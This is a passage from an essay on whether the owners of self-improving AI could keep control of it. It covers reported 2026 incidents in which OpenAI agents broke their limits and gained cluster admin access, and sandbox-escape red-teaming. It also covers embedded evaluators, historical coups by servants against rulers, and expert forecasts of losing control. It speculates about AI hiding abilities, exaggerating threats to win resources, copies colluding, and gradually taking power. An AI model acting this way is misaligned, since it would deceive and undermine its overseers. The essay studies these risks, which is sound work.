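California, which is suing OpenAI, says the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae reports that OpenAI had made 27 of these cases public. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company had identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The company said it had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

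"Losing control" can mean anything from an agent visiting a forbidden website to hundreds of agents attacking a company. In terms of Aguirre's list, the agents in these 80 cases often broke the limits on their behaviour, but OpenAI could still shut them down once it knew what was happening.

The number also doesn't measure how often agents misbehaved without anyone noticing. If a company finds four in five incidents, 80 known cases would imply 20 unknown ones, but if it finds one in five, they would imply 320. The companies don't know what share they find, and a better monitor could make their record look worse by finding more incidents.

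California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and refusing to describe every incident the company knows about. Infobae reports that OpenAI answered one demand with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed and did not provide the documents the state wanted. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company is hiding incidents or has not finished finding them.

METR therefore called for independent investigations of such incidents, The Decoder reported. Investigators would try to find out whether the agents had deceived people or colluded, what in their training caused the behaviour, and whether the company's fix would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. If the ten owners' AI designed a successor every month, the next system could be ready before the investigation finished.

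### Stopping and starting again

The leaders had much less trouble stopping their AI than finding out what it was doing. On July 19, OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym tests. It later isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents resisted.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, on the latest models it meant to release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. Mediafax cites a source's estimate that about a quarter of the engineers responsible for production systems moved to security work that month.

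| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, August | Two weeks | It resumed |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | It went ahead |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models, September | 11 days by OpenAI's count, five by California's | Both resumed on October 1 |
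| The October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model | It shelved the release | By November, there were reports of a delay to GPT-6.2 Astra |

The two counts of how long the September pause lasted seem to differ mainly because they start on different days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's figure, which starts from the incident on September 20. California appears to count from September 25, when OpenAI announced the pause. OpenAI announced only on October 23 that it had resumed training, so for three weeks the public could not tell whether the pause was still in force.

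OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted computers. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while also hiding their activity from its monitors. OpenAI had to assume that the agents tried their hardest and reported everything they found, as in any test where an AI plays the attacker.

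OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. The company gave up a planned product, which is stronger evidence that it is willing to stop a release than a promise would be. However, a company can still use a model it withholds from the public for its own research, where the model might help design its successor. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had not confirmed any link between the incidents and the reported delay to GPT-6.2 Astra.

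In August, Anthropic said that it too had paused some work, halting external cybersecurity evaluations and suspending some of its riskier training for several weeks. These examples show that company leaders could interrupt valuable work after a serious scare. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and METR's fuller kind of investigation might have taken longer.

The systems were also far from a closed loop. People still started the training runs, assigned the chips and did most of the research, so the leaders could often pause just by telling their staff not to start the next run. In a closed loop, they might have to interrupt a system that was managing the computers. During the July incident, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but the company could still take back control.

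### What the companies promised

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the commitment in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This condition exists because if one company stops and its rivals don't, the most capable AI may end up with a less careful developer. But if every leading company adopts the same rule and they are all about equally advanced, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, however dangerous their systems are. A company with a clear lead would have to pause, but it might also be the most confident that it could manage without pausing.

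Anthropic did more than this minimum that summer by suspending some work after the incidents. But the owners decided how much to suspend and when to resume, and such decisions may become harder once the public stops paying attention.

On September 12, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he had published an essay arguing for slower development of advanced AI after researchers left his company and voiced fears about the technology. He also promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly endorsed the idea and pledged to do the same.

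It is unclear how much effect the calls to slow down had on their own. OpenAI paused training in September after a new incident, and restarted it less than three weeks after the two men had spoken. Both men may have sincerely wanted a slower race but been unwilling to slow down alone, as game theory would predict for rival developers.

At the end of September, several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encouraged them, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC reports that President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". An accord like this gives leaders who already want to be careful a public reason to be, and leaders who ignore it can expect some embarrassment, but it can't force them to stop. California's lawsuit might have more effect, because the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it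 tests its models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators have often tested AI models only shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that a misaligned model in internal use might sabotage its successor. An evaluator who saw only the finished successor might never find out.

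By mid-October, Anthropic had given a six-person team from METR the same access as employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security professionals. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the move the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but thought that six people could not audit a company like Anthropic. He warned that the team would get as many documents as an employee does and would spend most of its time keeping up with them.

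Anthropic's numbers support Krell's concern. The company had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, so each of the six people would have had 5,000 to watch. They could do better by choosing what to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that developers make specific claims about safety and that evaluators try to confirm or disprove them. For example, checking a claim that monitors cover every training run is much easier than checking everything the agents wrote. But six people could still miss a danger that none of the claims covered.

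OpenAI took longer and offered less. It signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16, 65 days after Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and reports that they would see some unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hopes it will be a first step.

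He also thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. ITPro, however, describes it as a response to political pressure, and OpenAI itself linked the agreements to the White House accord. If OpenAI gave the access because of pressure, it could narrow that access again when the pressure eased.

While OpenAI was still negotiating, it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to outside assessment. Whoever is right, frightened staff would be a problem for the owners too. The team that saw the message board in May could have prevented the attack only if someone had told the people in charge what it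 saw.

Apollo's part of the OpenAI programme comes closest to investigating what the ten owners would need to know. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months inside the company investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will study how training might encourage this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that the team can examine only the models and training periods agreed beforehand, and that OpenAI may withhold material to protect its security and intellectual property. Apollo has kept the right to tell the public about the limits on its work.

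## Historical cases of rulers and their more capable servants

In 2026, AI companies could still switch off their systems, so those events are weak evidence about owners whose AI is stronger than they are. Rulers have often been in a position similar to those owners'. A king might need a general who could defeat him, or a minister who knew far more about the kingdom than he did. Ro (2025), in *The 'Second Image' and Contemporary Civil-Military Relations*, says people have been asking "Who guards the guardians?" for nearly two thousand years. The problem, according to Ro, is that civilian politicians have legitimacy but soldiers have the weapons.

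The ten owners are more like a ruler who appointed, trained or armed his own servant than like the peoples defeated in the conquests that writers on AI often cite. Cortés, for example, defeated the much larger Aztec Empire, but he never worked for the Aztecs.

### Four rulers and their servants

The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany. The mayor of the palace managed the king's household and, by the late seventh century, also made the kingdom's real decisions. The courtier Einhard writes in *The Life of Charlemagne* that the last king had long hair, a beard, a throne and one small country estate, and travelled by ox cart. The king received ambassadors from everywhere and answered them as if on his own authority, but others had suggested his answers or forced them on him. Einhard served the family that replaced these kings, so he had good reason to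 make them look ridiculous, but if his account is even partly accurate, the king was in control in name only.

The change took several generations. In 687 the mayor Pepin of Herstal won a civil war and became the kingdom's effective ruler. His son Charles Martel seized church lands and used them to support heavily armed cavalry, according to the foreword to a modern edition of Einhard, so the best soldiers owed their living to the mayor. When the king died in 737, Charles ruled for four years without appointing a new one. Charles's son, Pepin the Short, deposed Childeric III in 751, sent him to a monastery and took the crown with the pope's support.

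The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from Iraq, relied on Turkish slave-soldiers. These men came from far away and had no ties to local factions, so they were supposed to be loyal to the caliph alone. Al-Mu'tasim, who became caliph in 833, greatly enlarged this guard and built a new capital at Samarra, partly to house it. Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861, after he tried to reduce their commanders' power. Four more caliphs reigned in the next nine years, and at least three of them died violently. The Abbasids later recovered some authority when a caliph's brother took command of the army.

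The Ayyubid sultans, Saladin's family, also depended on slave-soldiers called mamluks, usually Kipchak Turks from Central Asia who trained as mounted archers. *The Mamluk Sultanate*, a short teaching text, notes that mamluks were often loyal to their commanders rather than to the sultan. Al-Salih became sultan of Egypt in 1240 and bought large numbers of mamluks. He died in 1249 during a French crusade, and in May 1250 the mamluks murdered his son and took power. *Synopsis of Events* (2022), a chapter in a history of the Mamluk state, describes the state's founding as a revolt of slave-soldiers against their patron.

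The new rulers then had the same problem. In 1260, soon after the mamluks defeated the Mongols, the commander Baybars murdered their sultan and replaced him. The paperclip AI in Gans's paper avoids being overthrown by never switching on a helper that could overpower it.

The Ottoman sultans eventually defeated the Janissaries, an infantry corps that began in the fourteenth century as an elite force of slave-soldiers. The Janissaries killed Sultan Osman II in 1622, when he was planning to replace them, and in 1807 they helped overthrow Selim III, who had built a new army alongside them. Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, spent years appointing loyal officers and strengthening his artillery. When the Janissaries mutinied against his reforms in June 1826, his gunners shelled their barracks and killed thousands. By then many Janissaries worked mainly as craftsmen or traders, and they had lost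 so much of their value in war that they were no longer his most capable soldiers.

| Ruler and servants | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merovingian kings and their mayors | Pepin of Herstal wins the civil war, 687 | Pepin the Short takes the crown, 751 | 64 |
| Abbasid caliphs and their Turkish guard | Al-Mu'tasim becomes caliph, 833 | Guards murder al-Mutawakkil, 861 | 28 |
| Ayyubid sultans and their mamluks | Al-Salih becomes sultan of Egypt, 1240 | Mamluks murder his heir, 1250 | 10 |
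| Ottoman sultans and the Janissaries | Janissaries kill Osman II, 1622 | Mahmud II destroys the corps, 1826 | 204 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, but even the fastest of these changes took about ten years. In that time, an AI that designed a successor every month would go through 120 generations.

We could easily find four other rulers whose servants stayed loyal. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, avoid choosing individual cases by comparing how long rulers lasted in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but Christian kings later ruled longer than Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney think this was because of how rulers raised their armies. European kings got soldiers through local lords, who could bargain with the king and limit what he did. Sultans who imported mamluks depended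 less on local elites, who therefore had less power to bargain.

If this is right, the sultans shortened their reigns by replacing uncooperative partners with soldiers they expected to be more obedient. Owners who replace their staff with AI might make a similar mistake. But the two regions differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish why the sultans' reigns were shorter.

### Where the people in charge kept control

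Elected politicians command armies that could quickly overthrow them, but in established democracies coups almost never happen. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson attributes this partly to what soldiers expect of one another. American soldiers are loyal to the constitution and believe their colleagues are too, so anyone considering a coup would expect the others to stop him.

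Davidson takes this idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own countrymen, and nobody wants to be on the losing side, so most support whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the army might take power even if most of the others prefer the old government, because each of them sees no resistance and assumes that everyone else has accepted the new one.

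Civilian control of the military also has unclear limits. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion in the United States when a senior commander refuses a president's apparently lawful order to use force in ways that could violate the public's liberties. An AI with decent values might likewise refuse its owners' orders.

Shareholders usually know much less about a business than its managers do. They rely on auditors, on courts that enforce contracts, and on other managers who would like the job. Dismissing a manager is harder when there is no acceptable replacement, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman and did so, but the company could not easily carry on without him. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire him and his team. Within five days he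 was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

A few officials also control nuclear weapons, and nobody is known to have set one off without authorization. From 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held American nuclear weapons in peacetime as a safeguard. During the 1950s the government moved most of them to the armed forces, because a surprise attack might leave no time to hand them over. In the 1960s it began fitting weapons with coded locks, so the people holding a weapon could not arm it without a code from their superiors. It also required two people to be present for critical steps, so one disloyal officer could not act alone.

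The table shows what helped people keep control in each case and what might go wrong if someone relied on the same thing to control AI.

| Who kept control | What helped | The difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmud II over the Janissaries | Another armed force | Only another AI may be strong enough |
| Elected politicians over armies | Shared norms, and soldiers' trust that others will follow them | Copies of one model might all abandon the norms together |
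| Shareholders over managers | Auditors, courts and other people who can do the job | Auditors may not understand the work, and no person may be able to do it |
| Officials over nuclear weapons | Physical locks and the two-person rule | A bomb doesn't try to open its lock, but an AI might |

### How dictators lose power

Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 in ways their constitutions did not provide for. He could establish how 303 fell. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. If insiders removed none of the 13 leaders whose fall was unclear, their share would be 65%.

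This is strong evidence that dictators have more to fear from insiders than from popular uprisings. Some uprisings also succeed only because the ruler's servants stop obeying. When Romanians rose against Nicolae Ceauşescu in 1989, the army eventually refused to keep using force against them, and within three days he was under arrest. An AI could likewise bring down its owners without attacking them, if it stopped working when they needed it most.

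Svolik's 68% excludes dictators who died naturally or left office by constitutional means, so the share of all dictators removed by insiders is lower. He also uses "coup" for a removal by any insider, whether or not soldiers took part, and some of those insiders were colleagues rather than servants. Leonid Brezhnev, for example, was Nikita Khrushchev's colleague in the Communist Party leadership when he replaced him in 1964. The equivalent among the ten owners would be a quarrel between two of them, with the AI still obedient to the winner.

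Coups look less common if we count every change of leader, in democracies as well as dictatorships. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all leadership changes. Counts also depend on definitions. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* describes one dataset with 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024, and another in which coups account for just over half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015.

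Some dictators made themselves safe from their allies. Svolik calls them "established autocrats", and his examples include Joseph Stalin, Fidel Castro and Saddam Hussein. Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign invasion removed Saddam. Such a ruler usually starts as one leader among several and takes a little more power at a time. His allies could rebel at each step, but they aren't sure of winning, so they may do nothing. Each success leaves them weaker, until they can no longer threaten him. Svolik thinks this happens rarely, but in all kinds of dictatorship.

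The ten owners could try to become established autocrats over their AI, but the AI could also gradually gain power over them. If it asked for a little more freedom each month, no single request might seem to justify a costly shutdown, until the owners could no longer shut it down. Svolik suggests that regular meetings and formal rules help a dictator's allies notice such attempts to gain power early. The owners might benefit from a fixed list of powers the AI must not have, which they could check every month.

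### A general who knows more than the ruler

A ruler needs an army strong enough to defeat his enemies, but such an army can also overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev think the usual account overlooks that a general who seizes power still has to deal with the enemy that made the army necessary. A serious threat may therefore keep him loyal.

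In their model, a ruler chooses a general and gives him resources. The general's strength, s, is his competence multiplied by those resources. He decides whether to attempt a coup against the ruler's own guards, who have a strength of 1. Whoever is in power afterwards faces an outside threat of strength T. In any fight, each side's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength. The general stays loyal if

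T ≥ (s / c) × (s / (s + 1) − b − c).

Here b is the value of his present position, on a scale where ruling the country is worth 1, and c is how much he loses by attempting a coup. The table uses McMahon and Slantchev's illustrative values of 0.25 for b and 0.3 for c.

| General's strength | Outside threat | Chance of defeating the threat | Value of loyalty to him | Value of a coup to him | What he does |
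|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.10 | Stays loyal |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 | Attempts a coup |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 0.08 | −0.08 | Stays loyal |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.14 | Stays loyal |

In the second row, the general has an 80% chance of defeating the guards and then an 80% chance of defeating the threat. A coup is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.34.

In the model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup. If the threat is 4, she can give the general a strength of 4. If it is 1, she can keep him loyal by limiting his strength to about 2.2, although she would prefer a strength of 3 against that threat. Coups happen only when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler doesn't. If she prepares for a threat of 4 and the real threat is 1, he overthrows her. If she makes the opposite mistake, he stays loyal but will probably lose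 the war.

The ten owners may have to ask their AI how close a rival company is to overtaking them. If the AI reports that the rival is very close, they have a reason to give the AI more chips and more freedom. If they do so when the rival is actually far behind, they put themselves in the second row of the table. A power-seeking AI would therefore gain by exaggerating the threat. The owners would be safer with information about their rivals from a source other than their own AI.

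McMahon and Slantchev also find that a ruler should always choose the most competent general available and control him by limiting his resources, because a fool would waste the resources he was given. As evidence, they followed the careers of 27 senior Iraqi commanders after the war with Iran ended in 1988. At least 19 kept their posts or won promotion, although Saddam Hussein had learned during the war which commanders were good and might have been expected to purge them once he no longer needed them. McMahon and Slantchev consider this small sample only suggestive.

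This advice becomes harder to follow when the servant keeps improving. If an AI's competence doubles every four months, the owners must halve its resources every four months to keep its strength the same. After two years it could have only one sixty-fourth of the chips it started with. A company racing its competitors would be unlikely to accept that.

The model also assumes that the ruler can judge a general's competence, but Saddam misjudged his commanders at the start of the war. The owners might misjudge their AI too, especially if it hid some of its abilities. The model further assumes that the game ends once someone has faced the threat. A real ruler must then live with a powerful general and no enemy to keep him loyal, so McMahon and Slantchev suggest that some rulers may prefer to keep an enemy. Finally, every general in the model would take power if he were certain to succeed, but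 an AI might not want to.

### How far an AI resembles a palace guard

In some ways, the ten owners are better placed than a caliph. They can make a thousand copies of an AI, put each copy through a staged revolt and count how many join in. They can then retrain the ones that did, or go back to the version they trusted the year before. A caliph could do none of this with his guards. The owners may also be able to read some of the AI's reasoning, while human plotters can keep their thoughts to themselves. But these advantages depend on the AI not recognising the tests, and on the owners finding the right faults to correct.

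Copying also changes how a conspiracy would work. In Singh's account, soldiers who dislike a government may still obey it because they don't know what the others think, and asking could be dangerous. Copies of one AI model, by contrast, have good reason to expect one another to make the same choice. This protects the owners from a small disloyal faction if the model is loyal, but if it is disloyal, all the copies could turn against them at once, without the secret meetings that might have exposed the plot. Even a small disloyal minority could be enough, as in Davidson's example of an automated army in which 10% of the AIs are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% do nothing in a crisis.

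Mahmud II could wait 18 years to act against the Janissaries because they were becoming less useful as soldiers while his other troops improved. An AI that designs better successors, by contrast, becomes harder to replace every month, so its owners would do better to act early, when they have the least evidence that anything is wrong.

The servants also had a different kind of advantage from the one a self-improving AI might have. The guards were stronger than the caliphs, and the mayors were better informed than the kings, but they were all human, and their plans were not beyond human understanding. A caliph could understand that his commanders wanted money, land and high office, even when he couldn't refuse them. These cases therefore resemble the milder futures that Conitzer describes, in which people can still follow what the AI is doing.

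### Rulers whose power was never secure

Some people object that past rulers are a poor guide because rivals could always overthrow them and their advisers had reasons to lie. For instance, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals to do it that he crippled production in later years. An owner with an obedient superintelligence would have neither problem, so on this view the long record of palace coups has little relevance to him.

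This argument, like the one for a single secure ruler, assumes that the AI will obey. Until the owner knows that it will, he depends on it much as the Merovingian kings depended on their mayors of the palace.

The servants' power was never secure either. The Abbasid family regained some of its authority, and Mahmud II used other soldiers against the Janissaries. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because it could not run the country well without its opponents' cooperation. An AI that could run the power stations, the factories and the army by itself would not need anyone's cooperation, so owners who lost control of it might never regain control.

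## What experts and insiders expect

History can suggest how owners might lose control of a superintelligence, but not how likely that is or how soon it might happen. Several organisations have asked researchers and forecasters when AI will be able to improve itself without people, and whether people could control it. News reports often merge the answers to these two questions.

Suppose Anna sees a 60% chance of self-improving AI by 2028, and a 10% chance that people lose control of it if it arrives. Ben puts these chances at 20% and 50%. Multiplying each pair gives an overall chance of losing control of 6% for Anna and 10% for Ben, so Anna expects the technology sooner but is less worried about it.

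### When AI might build its own successor

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system "could autonomously build its own successor". Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* adds that he meant without human involvement. Clark was predicting what a system would be able to do. A company could still make people approve every step, and the successor might be only slightly better.

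Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR survey in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) gave an 8–20% chance that "effective compute" would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. These estimates are consistent with Clark's forecast, because an AI could learn to build its successor while a shortage of chips kept progress slow.

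The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the latest survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The answers therefore predate the models and incidents of 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute set a high bar for AGI, requiring AI that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It asked when most of its own panel would agree that such AI existed.

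| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI can build its successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's forecasters, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 8–20% by 2029 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2042 |
| The same survey of researchers | AI can automate every occupation | Even chance by 2098 |
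| The institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

AI researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every job are 56 years apart, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. A reader could quote either date as what AI researchers expect.

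Researchers disagree about whether self-improving AI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26% said it already did, 21% expected it within two years, 35% thought it would take three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen.

Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. The poll described a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue with less human help. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including some that make it better at changing itself. It might meet the poll's definition, but that wouldn't show that general intelligence can keep accelerating by itself.

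### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If the forecasts had been as likely to be too late as too early, we would expect the date to move in both directions. The pattern suggests that researchers had expected too little progress, though four surveys of different people can't prove a bias.

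The Forecasting Research Institute saw something similar over a much shorter period, when a new model nearly met some of the panel's forecasts while the survey was still under way. Portfolio notes that the institute's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies do. Recent results therefore fit the company heads' view of the pace of progress better, although company heads also have the most to gain from optimistic forecasts.

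Some published forecasts have also been easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the institute's panel, includes a correction about a 23% forecast for a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had presented 23% as the probability of the scenario, but the average expert had expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. Someone who was sure the scenario would not happen could still expect a fifth of the panel to choose it.

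A forecaster's good record on AI progress would give the ten owners little evidence about whether they could control the result. Forecasts of human extinction are particularly hard to test. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% while the other puts it at 1%. If humanity survives the decade, you should trust the more optimistic forecaster only slightly more, by 52% to 48%.

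### Surveys about losing control

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received responses from 738 researchers, about 17% of those contacted. The survey asked some of them for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10%.

The group asked other respondents for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 5%. This is lower than the median for disasters caused by losing control of AI. Taken together, the two answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause a disaster. Only about 150 people answered each question, so the difference may be due to chance. Mentioning a loss of control may also have made disaster seem more likely by bringing a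 particular story to mind.

Answers also varied with the wording of the question in the larger 2023 survey, where between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

By December 2024 the median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance across three pooled versions of the question. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. If researchers who would give at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 34%. The survey probably also included too few people from leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

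Owners who asked an AI for a second opinion would probably get much the same answer as they would from experts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models about existential risk from AI in general. Kauk thinks their answers probably echo their training data, which includes published surveys of experts.

None of these figures is the probability that the ten owners lose control. A respondent might well say humanity had been disempowered if the owners kept control of an obedient AI and used it to rule everyone else permanently. The same respondent might not say so if an AI escaped its owners but treated people well.

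Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two dangers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The specialists rated concentration of power and AI misalignment separately, estimating for each the chance of a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

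| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new precautions | Chance with practical, affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The gap between the two risks is too small to mean much, since the margin of error for the 18% estimate alone runs from 12% to 25%. The specialists also had no tested forecasting record. In an earlier tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

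Researchers in the AI Impacts survey worried more about people with powerful AI than about the AI itself. Around 70% said authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents could worry about rulers using AI this way without believing that the rulers would always keep control of it.

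For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. In 17 interviews, the researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Researchers raised concentration of power in only six interviews, although the abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck in research and said that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

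### What insiders say

Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, said on November 22, 2026, that he found it hard to imagine that humanity could "maintain control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or control a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* also reports his strong belief that the industry could take a different path and give people more power over their lives.

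Wang does not say which constraints would be enough. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he also does not say whether Meta is on the "default path" he criticises. The next day Wang defended Meta's record and said that its head, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted every company to use most of its computing power for customers instead of self-improvement. That could make AI safer, but it would also benefit Meta if its rivals were ahead in automating research.

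Jacob Coxon had just resigned when he spoke out, so he had less to gain from his employer. He had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his claim that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He was describing his colleagues' beliefs, and some of them confirmed his account. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he also said that executives and senior researchers often sounded calmer in the press than in private.

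Other researchers have given numerical estimates of the danger. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that several of them gave to the nonprofit Palisade Research. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the figure below, which Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton gave the BBC.

| Who | Chance that AI kills everyone | Period or condition |
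|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | Potentially within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (reported) | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

If the annual risk stays constant, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, and a 70% risk over three years is about 33% a year. People who agree that the danger is serious can therefore disagree about the annual risk by a factor of about thirty. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, and it admits that they are unrepresentative, with too many from safety teams. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI company pays her.

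Paul Christiano, whose scenario of people gradually delegating their decisions to AI came up earlier, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, fears that nobody would control a superintelligence, which he thinks is the more likely outcome. He also fears what would happen if a company's leaders did stay in control. In an Epoch TV interview, which Burg and Jekielek reported for The Epoch Times, he said those leaders would have "the most insane concentration of power in a tiny group of people" in history. Nationalising the companies would move that power to the president, which also worries him. He would rather require the leading companies to slow down and spend more of their resources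 on customers and medical research. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, is known for such forecasts, so his reputation depends partly on people taking them seriously.

### What sceptics say

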